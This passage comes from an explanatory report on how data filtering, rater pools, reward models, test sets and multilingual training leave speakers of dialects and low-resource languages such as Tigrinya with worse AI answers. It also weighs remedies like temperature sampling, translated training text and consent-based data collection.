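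Filters also remove dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for African American English in 12 open collections of mainly English training text. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18 percent in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English.

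The clearest evidence comes from C4, a collection of web pages that exists in filtered and unfiltered versions. The filter deletes every page containing a word on a list of offensive words. It removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that a classifier had labeled as African American English, reducing their number from 447,032 to 280,604.

But the classifier often makes mistakes. Three speakers of the dialect checked a sample from C4 and found dialect features in only 45 percent of the documents classified with the lowest confidence and 23 percent of those classified with the highest. Some of the documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Of the texts in the filtered version of C4 that did contain dialect features, the speakers judged that 51 percent were probably not by native speakers, including some from companies' social media accounts. They also found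 fewer offensive and stereotyped texts in the filtered version than in the unfiltered one. Removing the word filter would therefore add imitations and offensive texts to the training data along with real dialect.

### Filters in newer datasets

Some developers now adjust their filters to each language. *FineWeb2* (2025) warns that using the same filters for every language can remove the wrong text. For example, a word-length limit that suits English could discard good pages in a language with longer words. FineWeb2 instead sets its thresholds from statistics for each language. The release also includes the text from before filtering, so anyone can compare the two versions and see whose pages were removed.

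*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes how an Arabic model was built, including filtering that may discard a small portion of useful text but is considered acceptable because it removes far more noise. That trade-off is reasonable if the loss is spread evenly, but if most of the discarded text is in Moroccan or Egyptian Arabic, a small overall loss could be a large one for speakers of those dialects.

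Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 61 percent of those mentioning women and 47 percent of those mentioning men. Because this comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, it doesn't show that filters flag sentences about women more often overall. It is also weak evidence about how filters treat women's own writing, since anyone could have written the sentences.

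Two students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the ones that filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had chosen many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so that figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong.

Companies with closed models rarely describe their data filters in enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. Outsiders can test public filters of the same type, but the results are evidence about a common practice rather than any particular company's model.

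### Who writes and rates the answers

In post-training, a group can be missing from the requests, from the people who judge the answers, or from both. Recruitment is one place to look. When OpenAI hired people to rate answers for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it treated 75 percent agreement with its own researchers as a soft minimum, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). A rule like this screens out careless applicants, but it can also screen out careful ones who disagree because they come from a different background. Investigators can check for this by comparing pass rates across groups.

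Companies publish little about who their raters are. Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models says the company considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for some data collection, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found it unclear whether this included the ratings. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier research that most of Anthropic's raters were white crowd workers. That may no longer be true, since professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The book still lists who these people are as an open question.

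*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is an example of better documentation. It describes a public dataset rated by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were asked for their own opinions instead of following a rulebook. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest 249. A few people can supply many of the ratings, so an investigator should ask for each group's share of the ratings as well as its share of the raters.

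### Testing reward models on dialect

An investigator who can't find out who the raters were can still test the reward model trained on their choices. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 requests, each paired with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct when it gives the better answer the higher score. The study then used a rule-based program to rewrite the requests and both answers in African American English, changing grammar and spelling, and had the models score them again.

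All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On average, they chose the better answer in 74 percent of cases, down from 78. In one case, the request "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The reward model had correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that order after the request was reworded.

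The accuracy test doesn't quite match training. Assistants usually answer in standard English, so a realistic test would pair a dialect request with two standard English answers, but this one rewrote the answers in dialect too. Some of the new spellings also look like typing errors, such as "uploat" for "upload". Giving the standard versions a similar number of misspellings, as Harvey and colleagues did in their audit of Rufus, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from dialect.

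Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give lower scores to dialect itself. On the program's rewrites, all 17 models scored the standard version higher. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, 6 models scored the standard version significantly higher, 9 scored the dialect version higher and 2 showed no significant difference. The human texts were mostly social media posts with no request attached, which reward models aren't built to score. Even so, the different results suggest that the lower scores for dialect in the rewrites were partly due to the artificial text.

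The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence of a problem than the apparent bias against dialect. It also bears more directly on quality of service, because a reward model that more often scores the worse answer higher trains the assistant less well to help these users. Mire and colleagues suggest that one cause is that reward models' training data contains little African American English.

### Groups missing from the test set

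An overall score can hide a badly served group even when the test includes it. If 1 percent of the questions come from the group and the model's accuracy on them falls from 90 to 40 percent, the overall score falls by only half a percentage point. If the test has no questions from the group, the score doesn't change.

Suresh and Guttag give an example from face analysis. Women with darker skin appeared in only 7.4 percent of the images in one common test set and 4.4 percent in another. A system could fail on every one of those images in the second set and still score above 95 percent.

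When tests leave out a group's language, more of that language can also be lost from the training data. Developers often choose data filters by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their test scores. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests, which draw on sources such as academic exams, are unlikely to contain African American English. A filter that removes the dialect would therefore not lower the models' scores on those tests.

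Counting a group's questions is an easy check, but their source matters too. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that for many of the smallest languages, the only available test text is religious, and the tools have often been trained on that same text. A high score then shows little about how a tool handles other kinds of text.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this audit are invented. The group makes up 5 percent of an assistant's intended users, and the developer starts with a million web pages.

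| Stage | Group's items | All items | Group's share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1 |
| Web pages collected | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Pages left after language identification | 6,000 | 946,500 | 0.63% | 0.13 |
| Pages left after quality filtering | 1,800 | 472,050 | 0.38% | 0.08 |
| Comparisons of answers rated by the group's members | 200 | 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.04 |
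| Test questions | 2 | 2,000 | 0.10% | 0.02 |

Language identification keeps 60 percent of the group's pages and 95 percent of everyone else's. The quality filter then keeps 30 percent of the group's remaining pages and 50 percent of the others. The group's share after each filter is

new share = p × g ÷ [p × g + (1 − p) × h]

where p is its share before the filter, g is the fraction of its pages that the filter keeps, and h is the fraction of other people's pages that it keeps. For language identification, this is 0.01 × 0.60 ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.95), or 0.63 percent.

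The group's largest single loss comes before any filter runs, because it has 5 percent of the users but only 1 percent of the pages. If both filters had treated its pages like everyone else's, it would have kept 4,750 pages instead of 1,800, but its share would still be only 1 percent. Even if the developer kept all 10,000 of the group's pages, including spam, the share would rise to only about 2 percent. The developer should repair the filters, but it also needs text from sources other than the web.

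The last two rows cover data that is collected separately, so better filters would not change them. The developer would have to recruit more raters from the group and write more test questions. With only two questions, the developer can't estimate the group's error rate.

An outsider studying a commercial assistant can usually estimate only the first two rows. The developer has the figures for the rest and could publish them without revealing the training text or the raters' names. Without those figures, an outsider can still write a few hundred test questions with members of the group and measure the service gap directly, but the results won't show which stage caused it.

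## Why thin coverage produces worse answers, and when the gap grows

Training aims for a low average error, and a small group contributes little to that average, so a model can serve that group poorly. If the group's members then stop using the system, they also stop supplying data for the next version. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modeled this process mathematically in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* and proposed a different training method. Their analysis explains only part of what happens in today's assistants, where one model handles many languages and training on one language can improve or worsen performance in another.

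### Why the lowest average error can neglect a small group

Suppose a system gives every user the same answer, which is a number. Of every 100 users, 90 need −1 and 10 need +1. Each user's error is the squared distance between the answer and the number they need, so the average error for an answer x is

average error = 0.9 × (x + 1)² + 0.1 × (x − 1)²

This is lowest at x = −0.8.

| Answer | Error, large group | Error, small group | Average error |
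|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the answer from 0 to −0.8 lowers the error by 0.96 for each person in the large group and raises it by 2.24 for each person in the small one. The average error still falls, from 1 to 0.36, because the large group has nine times as many people. An answer of 0 is best for the worst-served group, but ordinary training minimizes the average error, which leads to −0.8.

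### How the gap can grow

Hashimoto and colleagues then let users leave. The developer retrains the system in rounds on data from its current users, and the share of a group that stays after each round falls as its error rises. One rule they use is

share who stay = e^(−error)

With an answer of −0.8, 96 percent of the large group and 4 percent of the small group stay. If the system starts with 900 and 100 users, about 865 and 4 remain. If 90 and 10 new users then join, the small group's share is 1.4 percent, down from 10 percent, so retraining moves the answer to −0.97. The small group's error rises to 3.89, and only 2 percent of its members will stay after the next round. Real users probably don't leave this fast, but any rule under which more errors drive away more people also tends to shrink the small group's share.

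Groups that start out equal in size may not stay equal. When they are equal, the best answer is 0, everyone has an error of 1, and 37 percent of each group stay. Equal numbers of newcomers replace the rest. If one group then has one user more than usual and the other has one fewer, the extra user has a 37 percent chance of staying, which adds 0.37 users to the larger group on average. The answer also shifts slightly toward that group, which lowers its error and retains about 0.74 more users on average. The surplus therefore grows from 1 to 1.10, and it keeps growing until the answer suits only one group.

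For k groups of equal size with the same error R, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the equal start is unstable if

ρ > k × (1 − ν(R)) ÷ (−ν′(R))

Here ν(R) is the share of users who stay, and −ν′(R) is how fast that share falls as the error rises. The term ρ measures how strongly a change in the mix of users shifts error from one group to another. It is the largest eigenvalue of G H⁻¹ Gᵀ, where G lists how fast each group's error changes as the model changes, and H is the curvature of the average error. In the example, G is (2, −2) and H is 2, so ρ is (4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4. (The paper prints H as 1/2, its inverse, but gets the right result.) The right-hand side is 2 × 0.63 ÷ 0.37, or about 3.4. Since ρ is larger, the equal start is unstable.

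An equal start is unstable when helping one group hurts the others enough, and users react to errors strongly enough, to outweigh the balancing effect of new arrivals. Worse service doesn't always make an equal start less stable. If the groups needed −1.2 and +1.2 instead, 76 percent of each group would leave every round, and equal numbers of newcomers to each group would shrink any imbalance by about 8 percent a round.

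### Training for the people with the largest errors

As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well even if the mix of users shifts toward those it serves poorly. The developer chooses the smallest share of users a group can have and still be protected, such as 10 percent. The method then considers every reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original and minimizes the highest average error among them. That distance is large enough to include the case where all users come from one such group.

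In practice, this means minimizing

average of max(error − η, 0)²

where η is a threshold. Training ignores errors below the threshold and gives extra weight to the largest ones above it. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, which is useful when a company doesn't collect users' race or first language. In the example, a threshold of 1 gives an answer of 0, because any other answer leaves one group with an error above 1. A threshold of 0 gives −0.35, already much fairer than −0.8.

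Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task in which a program sorted points from two groups into two classes. The same number of newcomers joined each group every round. With ordinary training, accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while with the robust method it stayed at about 80 percent.

Researchers also tested the robust training method with people. They trained simple autocomplete programs on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African American English from 10 to 90 percent. A thousand online workers each used one of the programs to retype ten tweets, either in that dialect or in standard English. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the program. The researchers used these responses to simulate repeated retraining. In the simulation, the robust method raised median satisfaction with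 the dialect tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 70 to 85 percent, while both measures fell slightly for standard English.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The workers retyped assigned tweets, so they didn't necessarily speak the dialect, and nobody observed whether they left or stayed. The programs predicted each word from the one before it, which is far simpler than what a language model does.

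The method's main weakness is noisy data, because a corrupt example can look like a person whom the system serves badly. Suppose that 1 percent of the examples are corrupt and seem to need an answer of +3. If the developer set the method to protect groups as small as 1 percent, the answer would move to +1, halfway between −1 and +3, and the large group's error would be 4. Text in low-resource languages is often noisy, so this could be a serious problem for the groups that most need help. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions, because the examples with the largest errors may not come from the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

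### Why languages can help each other as well as compete

An assistant can recognize that a question is in Tigrinya and treat it differently from one in English, so a good English answer doesn't rule out a good Tigrinya one. Dialect speakers are closer to having to share one answer, since the same English words can mean different things and it may be unclear which meaning the user intends. Even when an assistant can tell languages apart, they all share the model's training budget and its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned.

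Sharing a model across languages can help, because what it learns from one language often carries over to another, an effect called transfer. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured transfer by comparing models trained on two languages in equal parts with models trained only on the target language. The transfer score is zero if the two-language model needs exactly twice as much text in total to predict the target language equally well, and positive if it needs less. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the scores of the others.

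English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs that shared a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that didn't, so most pairs interfered with each other at least slightly. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language in the comparison. Help also often went one way, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much help it got in return.

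Researchers call the cost of fitting more languages into one model the curse of multilinguality. From their experiments, Longpre and colleagues derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

error = E + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^−0.04 ÷ D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text per language. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The exponent 0.11 means each added language uses up some of the model's capacity, and −0.04 means each language needs slightly less text because the model also learns from text in the others. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. That takes 3.8 times as much computation, barely less than training four separate models would take.

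The formula assumes equal amounts of fresh text in every language, but Tigrinya has too little. A developer can train on the same text repeatedly, but Longpre and colleagues found that repetition brought diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025), however, found little sign of the curse. The researchers increased the number of languages in a three-billion-parameter model from 25 to 400 and kept English at 40 percent of the text. The model's prediction error in English was 2.678 in both cases. The results probably differ from those of the scaling-law experiments largely because of how the text was sampled. The added languages were rare and took up little of the training, whereas the scaling-law experiments gave every language an equal share. When Foroutan and colleagues gave smaller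 languages more weight, the English error rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707.

Their other experiments are more relevant to users of small languages. With a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, raising English's share to about 40 percent left the average prediction error in 29 other languages roughly unchanged, but raising it further increased the error. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, even a 60 percent English share did no harm. English therefore worsens predictions in other languages mainly when it replaces text in those languages.

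A small model has less capacity for its languages to share. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested how well a model of fixed size converts informal spellings into standard ones. Performance peaked at two or three languages and had fallen by about 40 percent at twelve, although every added language brought its own data. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space required to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 takes no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. The losses seen in practice may therefore come mostly from how developers train models, not from a basic limit.

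### How much size and reasoning help

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of several causes together. They gave open models 30,000 school mathematics problems, matched across 15 languages. The amount of web text in a language mattered more than any other language trait they tested. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of that amount roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 68. A 32-billion-parameter model working in Marathi did about as well as a 10-billion-parameter model working in English.

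Larger models and models that reasoned before answering had smaller gaps between languages with a lot of text and languages with little. Neither size nor reasoning reliably helped with languages whose grammar differs greatly from English, though this is harder to interpret because tokenizers also split those languages into more tokens.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, found no reliable evidence that larger open models have smaller performance gaps between English and other languages. Their estimate suggested that the gap narrows slightly with model size, but it was too uncertain to rule out no change.

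### What post-training does to grammar

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (October 2026), Chen and Jumelet used 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages to test models before and after post-training. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the other has a single agreement error, as in "many details remains". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. The table averages the scores of the largest model from each of six families.

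| Web text in the language | Accuracy before (percent) | Accuracy after (percent) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million tokens | 65.3 | 62.5 | 18% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 83.2 | 79.0 | 13% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 93.9 | 89.9 | 9% |
| Over 100 billion | 97.9 | 94.5 | 7% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the amount of text. Chen and Jumelet also conclude that post-training reduces accuracy most in low-resource languages, but this depends on how one measures the loss. The lowest tier lost the fewest percentage points, 2.8 compared with 3.3 in the highest tier. It lost the most only as a share of its accuracy above guessing (the last column), because it started with so little.

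Results for individual sentences support their conclusion more strongly. In every model family, the odds of losing a correct answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the highest, among pairs on which the original model was equally confident. But low-resource languages also seem to have gained more correct answers than others. In the largest Gemma 4 model, the rate of lost answers was 25.4 percent in the lowest tier and 8.0 percent in the highest, yet accuracy fell by about 7 points in both. Some of the extra lost answers may therefore have been lucky guesses.

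The loss also varied widely between model families, from 1.4 percent of above-chance accuracy in TinyAya to 30.9 percent in Gemma 4, so post-training doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. Part of the drop may come from the test, which put the sentences in a chat format only for the post-trained models. Agreement errors are also a small part of grammar, and grammar is only part of good service.

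### Three ways an answer can fail

Thin coverage can leave a model without a fact, unable to understand a question about it, or unable to state the answer in the user's language. An investigator can tell these failures apart by changing one part of the request at a time.

| Failure | Test | Result that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Ask the question in Tigrinya and in English | Both answers are wrong |
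| Failed comprehension | Add a correct English translation to the Tigrinya question | The answer becomes right |
| Failed expression | Ask in Tigrinya but request the answer in English | The English answer is right and the Tigrinya one is wrong |

Investigators using any parallel benchmark should first rule out faulty translations and grading. In one question that *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday".

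To look for missing knowledge, Romanou and colleagues collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and translated them into English. The questions have four options, so guessing gets about a quarter of them right. The researchers therefore pooled results from 23 models and counted a fact as missing only if the models together did no better than guessing in both the original language and English. That was true of 13.6 percent of questions about region-specific facts. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest rates of missing facts.

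Testing only in English would have exaggerated the problem for the four leading closed models, which answered regional questions 4.3 to 9.7 points better in the original language, while most open models did better in English. The leading models may have learned local facts from local text and recall them more easily in that language, although faulty translations could also explain some of the difference.

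Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested comprehension in models that reason in English before answering. They placed a correct English translation of each question at the start of the model's reasoning. On easier mathematics problems, this raised the small model Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 29.3 to 88.0 percent, closing almost nine-tenths of the gap with English. To test expression, they took the answer from the model's reasoning instead of its final reply, which raised the Swahili score only to 31.7 percent. For models reasoning in English, *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) similarly attributed 77 percent of wrong answers in low-resource languages to translation mistakes, compared with 30 percent in high-resource languages.

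But mathematics is a weak test of expression, because writing "42" takes little Swahili. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on translating single words and examined which word each would have produced at earlier stages of its processing. Sometimes the right concept appeared there in another language, often English, but the final word was wrong. These failures of expression accounted for most errors in 65 percent of language pairs for one model and 78 percent for the other. When the original word was in a low-resource language, failure to understand it was the more common problem. The method may overstate failures of expression, because it counts the concept as found if it appears at any earlier stage in any of the other languages tested.

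Both kinds of failure can affect the Tigrinya speaker, who needs the assistant to understand Tigrinya and to write it. The mathematics results of Enevoldsen and colleagues suggest that comprehension is only part of the problem. Languages with more text had the smallest advantage when models picked out the numbers in a problem, a larger one in the intermediate steps and the largest in the final answer. But one early mistake can spoil every later step, so this pattern doesn't prove that each stage fails separately. Some models also solved the problem but were marked wrong because they didn't put the answer in the required format. Answers followed the format 94.5 percent of the time in German and 77.1 percent in Marathi.

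### Whether the feedback loop happens in real assistants

In a complete feedback loop, poor answers drive a group away, the loss of its data makes the next model worse for that group, and the worse model drives more people away. No study described here shows this whole loop in a deployed assistant. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves only in theory that the loop can reinforce itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns that the loop may be hard to detect, since a speech recognizer that non-native speakers have abandoned collects data only from native speakers.

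The best evidence is the lower use of AI in countries where low-resource languages predominate. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 10.0 percent of working-age people in these countries use AI, compared with the 12.1 percent they would expect if language were not a barrier. But these countries may differ in other ways the researchers didn't adjust for, and the classification of countries by language is crude. It treats Chad as a high-resource country, presumably because French is an official language there, though many people in Chad speak other languages.

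Misra and colleagues found no significant change in this gap between 2024 and 2025. That is weak evidence against a loop, because the study could have missed an increase of up to 2 percentage points, which is about the size of the gap itself.

A language can also lose data when its speakers keep using a chatbot but switch to another language. Daepp and Slaughter found English overrepresented in chatbot use where models handled local languages poorly. A Tigrinya speaker who switches to English still counts as a user but no longer supplies Tigrinya conversations, so a company that tracks only its number of users in Eritrea would miss the loss.

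The link from lost users to a worse model is the least certain. Much pretraining text comes from the web, where people keep writing whether or not they use an assistant. User conversations and ratings matter more in post-training, so a loop would probably have the most effect there. A strong loop should generally widen the gaps between languages, but Burkert and colleagues found that the gap in translation quality narrowed between 2024 and 2026. A weaker loop could still be slowing that progress.

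A company could test for this loop using its own records. When a new version gets better or worse in one language, the company could track how many of that language's users stay, how many switch to English, and how much of the next round of feedback comes from them. It could then check whether the following version's errors change in the direction expected from the loop.

Another feedback loop can occur even if no users leave. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies what happens when a model's output ends up online and becomes training data for later models. Retraining on this data can make a model more useful overall while amplifying its biases. The effect is more stable if the model's outputs have the same mix as its training data, for example if it uses each form of a word about as often as people do.

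Languages with little text online may be especially exposed to errors in machine-written training data. If people have written 10 million words of Tigrinya online and 10 billion of English, adding 5 million machine-written words to each makes a third of the Tigrinya machine-written but only 0.05 percent of the English. If those words came from a model that writes poor Tigrinya, the next model could learn its mistakes, even if every Tigrinya speaker kept using the first one.

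## Reducing the gap, and what each remedy costs

A remedy works only if it addresses the cause of the gap. Collecting more Tigrinya text won't help much if a filter removes it, and even a perfect translator can't supply a filing deadline that the model never learned.

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little text exists online | Collect new text and speech | Years of local work | The data don't resemble what people ask |
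| Text exists, but training rarely uses it | Sample it more often | Less training on other languages | The model memorizes the text |
| The facts exist only in other languages | Translate text for training | Computing | Idioms and local facts stay missing |
| The model treats a dialect as an error | Train on the dialect or steer the model | Separate work for each dialect | The model imitates the dialect badly |
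| The model misreads the request | Translate it, rewrite it or ask what it means | The user's time | The meaning changes |
| The model can't answer reliably | Hand over to a person | Staff time and waiting | Nobody available speaks the language |

Two other remedies are narrower. Redesigning the tokenizer mainly lowers the price, and distributionally robust optimization can protect a group that nobody has labeled, but neither gives the model knowledge it lacks.

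### Collecting new data with consent

When a language has little text online, someone has to write or record more. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect speech from every district in India, more than 150,000 hours in total (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). Listening to all of it once would take one full-time reviewer, working about 2,000 hours a year, about 75 years.

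In September 2026, 60 signatories backed a joint commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. They aim for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in today's models to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as the World Bank, Senegal's digital ministry, the Ethiopia AI Institute and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

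The signatories promise to work on openly licensed data, benchmarks that track progress, usable models and applications, and practices that protect privacy, consent and communities' control of their data. Outsiders can check little of this yet because the commitment doesn't specify which languages it covers, how accurate a tool must be or how much each signatory will contribute. An app that responds in Tigrinya but gives people the wrong benefit deadline could count as a success.

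The signatories planned to settle the coalition's governance over the following year, and Pollard reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments. By late 2027, an outsider should be able to ask for a list of languages, a starting score for each and a record of what each signatory has delivered. CODI, a signatory that is itself a coalition, has called on the developers involved to test their systems on low-resource languages. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly told Pollard frankly that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular", but her statement doesn't measure how far they lag.

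Some communities don't want outsiders to collect data in their language. They may expect a company to sell it back to them, or fear that recordings will spread family stories or ceremonies beyond the people meant to hear them. The usual response is to ask for consent, which people who scrape the web seldom do. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose writing is used to train these models don't know it. The Mozilla Data Collective runs a platform where communities can share data on their own terms.

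Consent doesn't fully answer the objection, because once a community releases recordings under an open license, it can't realistically remove them from models already trained on them. Local control therefore has to include the right to choose a narrower license or to refuse. It is also unclear who can refuse, since elders may object to a dataset that younger speakers want. A community that refuses still needs services, which an agency can provide through human interpreters.

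### Sampling rare languages more often

If a developer draws training text in proportion to what is available, a model rarely sees a small language. Temperature sampling raises the small language's share:

share of language i = nᵢ^(1/τ) ÷ (sum of nⱼ^(1/τ) over all languages)

Here nᵢ is the amount of text in language i, and τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and a very high one gives every language nearly the same share. Suppose a developer has 10 billion words of English, 100 million of Swahili and 1 million of Tigrinya, and trains on 10 billion words in total.

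| Temperature | English share | Swahili share | Tigrinya share | Times the model reads the Tigrinya text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 90 |
| 4 | 70.6% | 22.3% | 7.1% | 706 |

Developers may use much milder settings. In *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a temperature of 1.21 reduced English's share of a data mixture for Southeast Asia from 94.3 to 89.7 percent.

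The last column of the table shows the main risk. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which uses the same formula for Chinese dialects, warns that sampling tiny datasets too often leads to overfitting, meaning that the model memorizes the text instead of learning the language. Longpre and colleagues estimate what repeated text is worth with this formula:

worth in fresh text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(r − 1))) ÷ λ]

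U is the amount of distinct text, r is the number of times the model reads it, and λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration, four readings would be worth 3.3 times the original text, but 90 readings would be worth only 6 times, which is the limit. Even these values may be too high, because repetition never does harm in the formula. *Mix, Don't Tune* (Jeha, Sedova and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which heavy repetition made models worse, and did so sooner in larger models than in small ones.

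Adding English text to the training data is a partial solution. In one set of experiments, researchers simulated scarcity by limiting Arabic to 200 million tokens, then trained models of four sizes with and without English. In the largest model, adding English lowered the prediction error in Arabic by 12.9 percent, compared with 3.1 percent from adjusting the training settings alone. The best mixture for that model was only 10 percent Arabic. At that share, the Arabic text is repeated about 50 times over a full training run, so repetition seems to do less damage when most of the other text is new.

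Jeha and colleagues estimate that adding English to the training text reduced prediction error as much as having 2 to 3 times as much Arabic text would, and improved accuracy on science questions as much as having 2 to 13 times as much. The higher figures probably overstate the benefit for local needs, because the questions were machine-translated from an English test and the model could learn the answers from English text. It would learn much less from that text about Eritrean benefit rules.

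A common objection to helping rare languages is that it slows progress for everyone else. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports this tradeoff in a small model. Its developers tested sampling more low-resource text by raising the temperature from 1.43 to 3.33. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 3.55 to 3.22 for low-resource text but worsened from 7.47 to 8.42 in one high-resource language. They decided against the extra sampling because they cared more about the high-resource languages.

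Foroutan and colleagues also found that English performance fell when they kept English at 40 percent of the training text but divided the rest more evenly among the other 25 languages. The model scored 50.1 percent on English benchmarks with natural proportions and 43.2 percent with a temperature of 3.3. They suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which lose text at the higher temperature. That explanation is uncertain because the model's prediction error in English was almost the same in both cases.

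The objection is therefore right when the training budget is fixed. A developer can avoid much of the loss by spending more on computing, since Foroutan and colleagues also found that adding text in other languages didn't worsen a model's English if it was still trained on enough English text. Many of the other remedies don't take training budget away from English either. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told Pollard that the language work would be worth doing even if AI stopped advancing, because people could use the results with existing tools.

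### Translated and synthetic text

Developers can also create training text by translating English text. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. The result includes 182 times as much Maltese as the largest comparable collection of text originally written in Maltese.

They then trained small models on either translated or original text and compared them in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. Models trained on translated text reached the same benchmark score with about 72 percent less training, and scored about 15 percent higher with equal training. Translation itself may not have caused any of these gains, because the English source had gone through stricter quality filters than the original text in the other languages, and many of the benchmarks were also translated from English.

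Models trained on translated text did worse on local knowledge. Those trained on original Norwegian were better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. In a blind comparison of fluency, people more often preferred the models trained on original text in five of six languages, although one of those languages had only 20 judgments. Scores from an AI judge showed no such disadvantage, so a developer who relied only on automatic grading could miss it.

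Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million hours of GPU time for their larger translation models alone. Models trained on text from far smaller translation models scored almost as well on standard benchmarks, but an AI judge rated them as less fluent. Nobody has yet tested the method in the languages that gained the most text, where translation is usually weakest.

A model can also write new training text directly in the language, though *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) found that the choice of model matters. One of the researchers, a native Tagalog speaker, rated 50 samples from each model. The models that scored higher on the study's own measure of teaching quality also wrote better Tagalog and referred to Filipino life more accurately. Weak samples could read like Western content with Tagalog words.

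*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) recommends recording where each text came from, finding and repairing bad output, and checking that the finished data improve a model. These records also let later developers exclude machine-written text.

### Teaching a model a dialect

Understanding a dialect and writing it are different skills, and one can improve without the other. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) trained three open models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. It then fine-tuned them either in the ordinary way on sample answers, or on answers that a program had rewritten in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Finally, it rewarded the models for writing in dialect.

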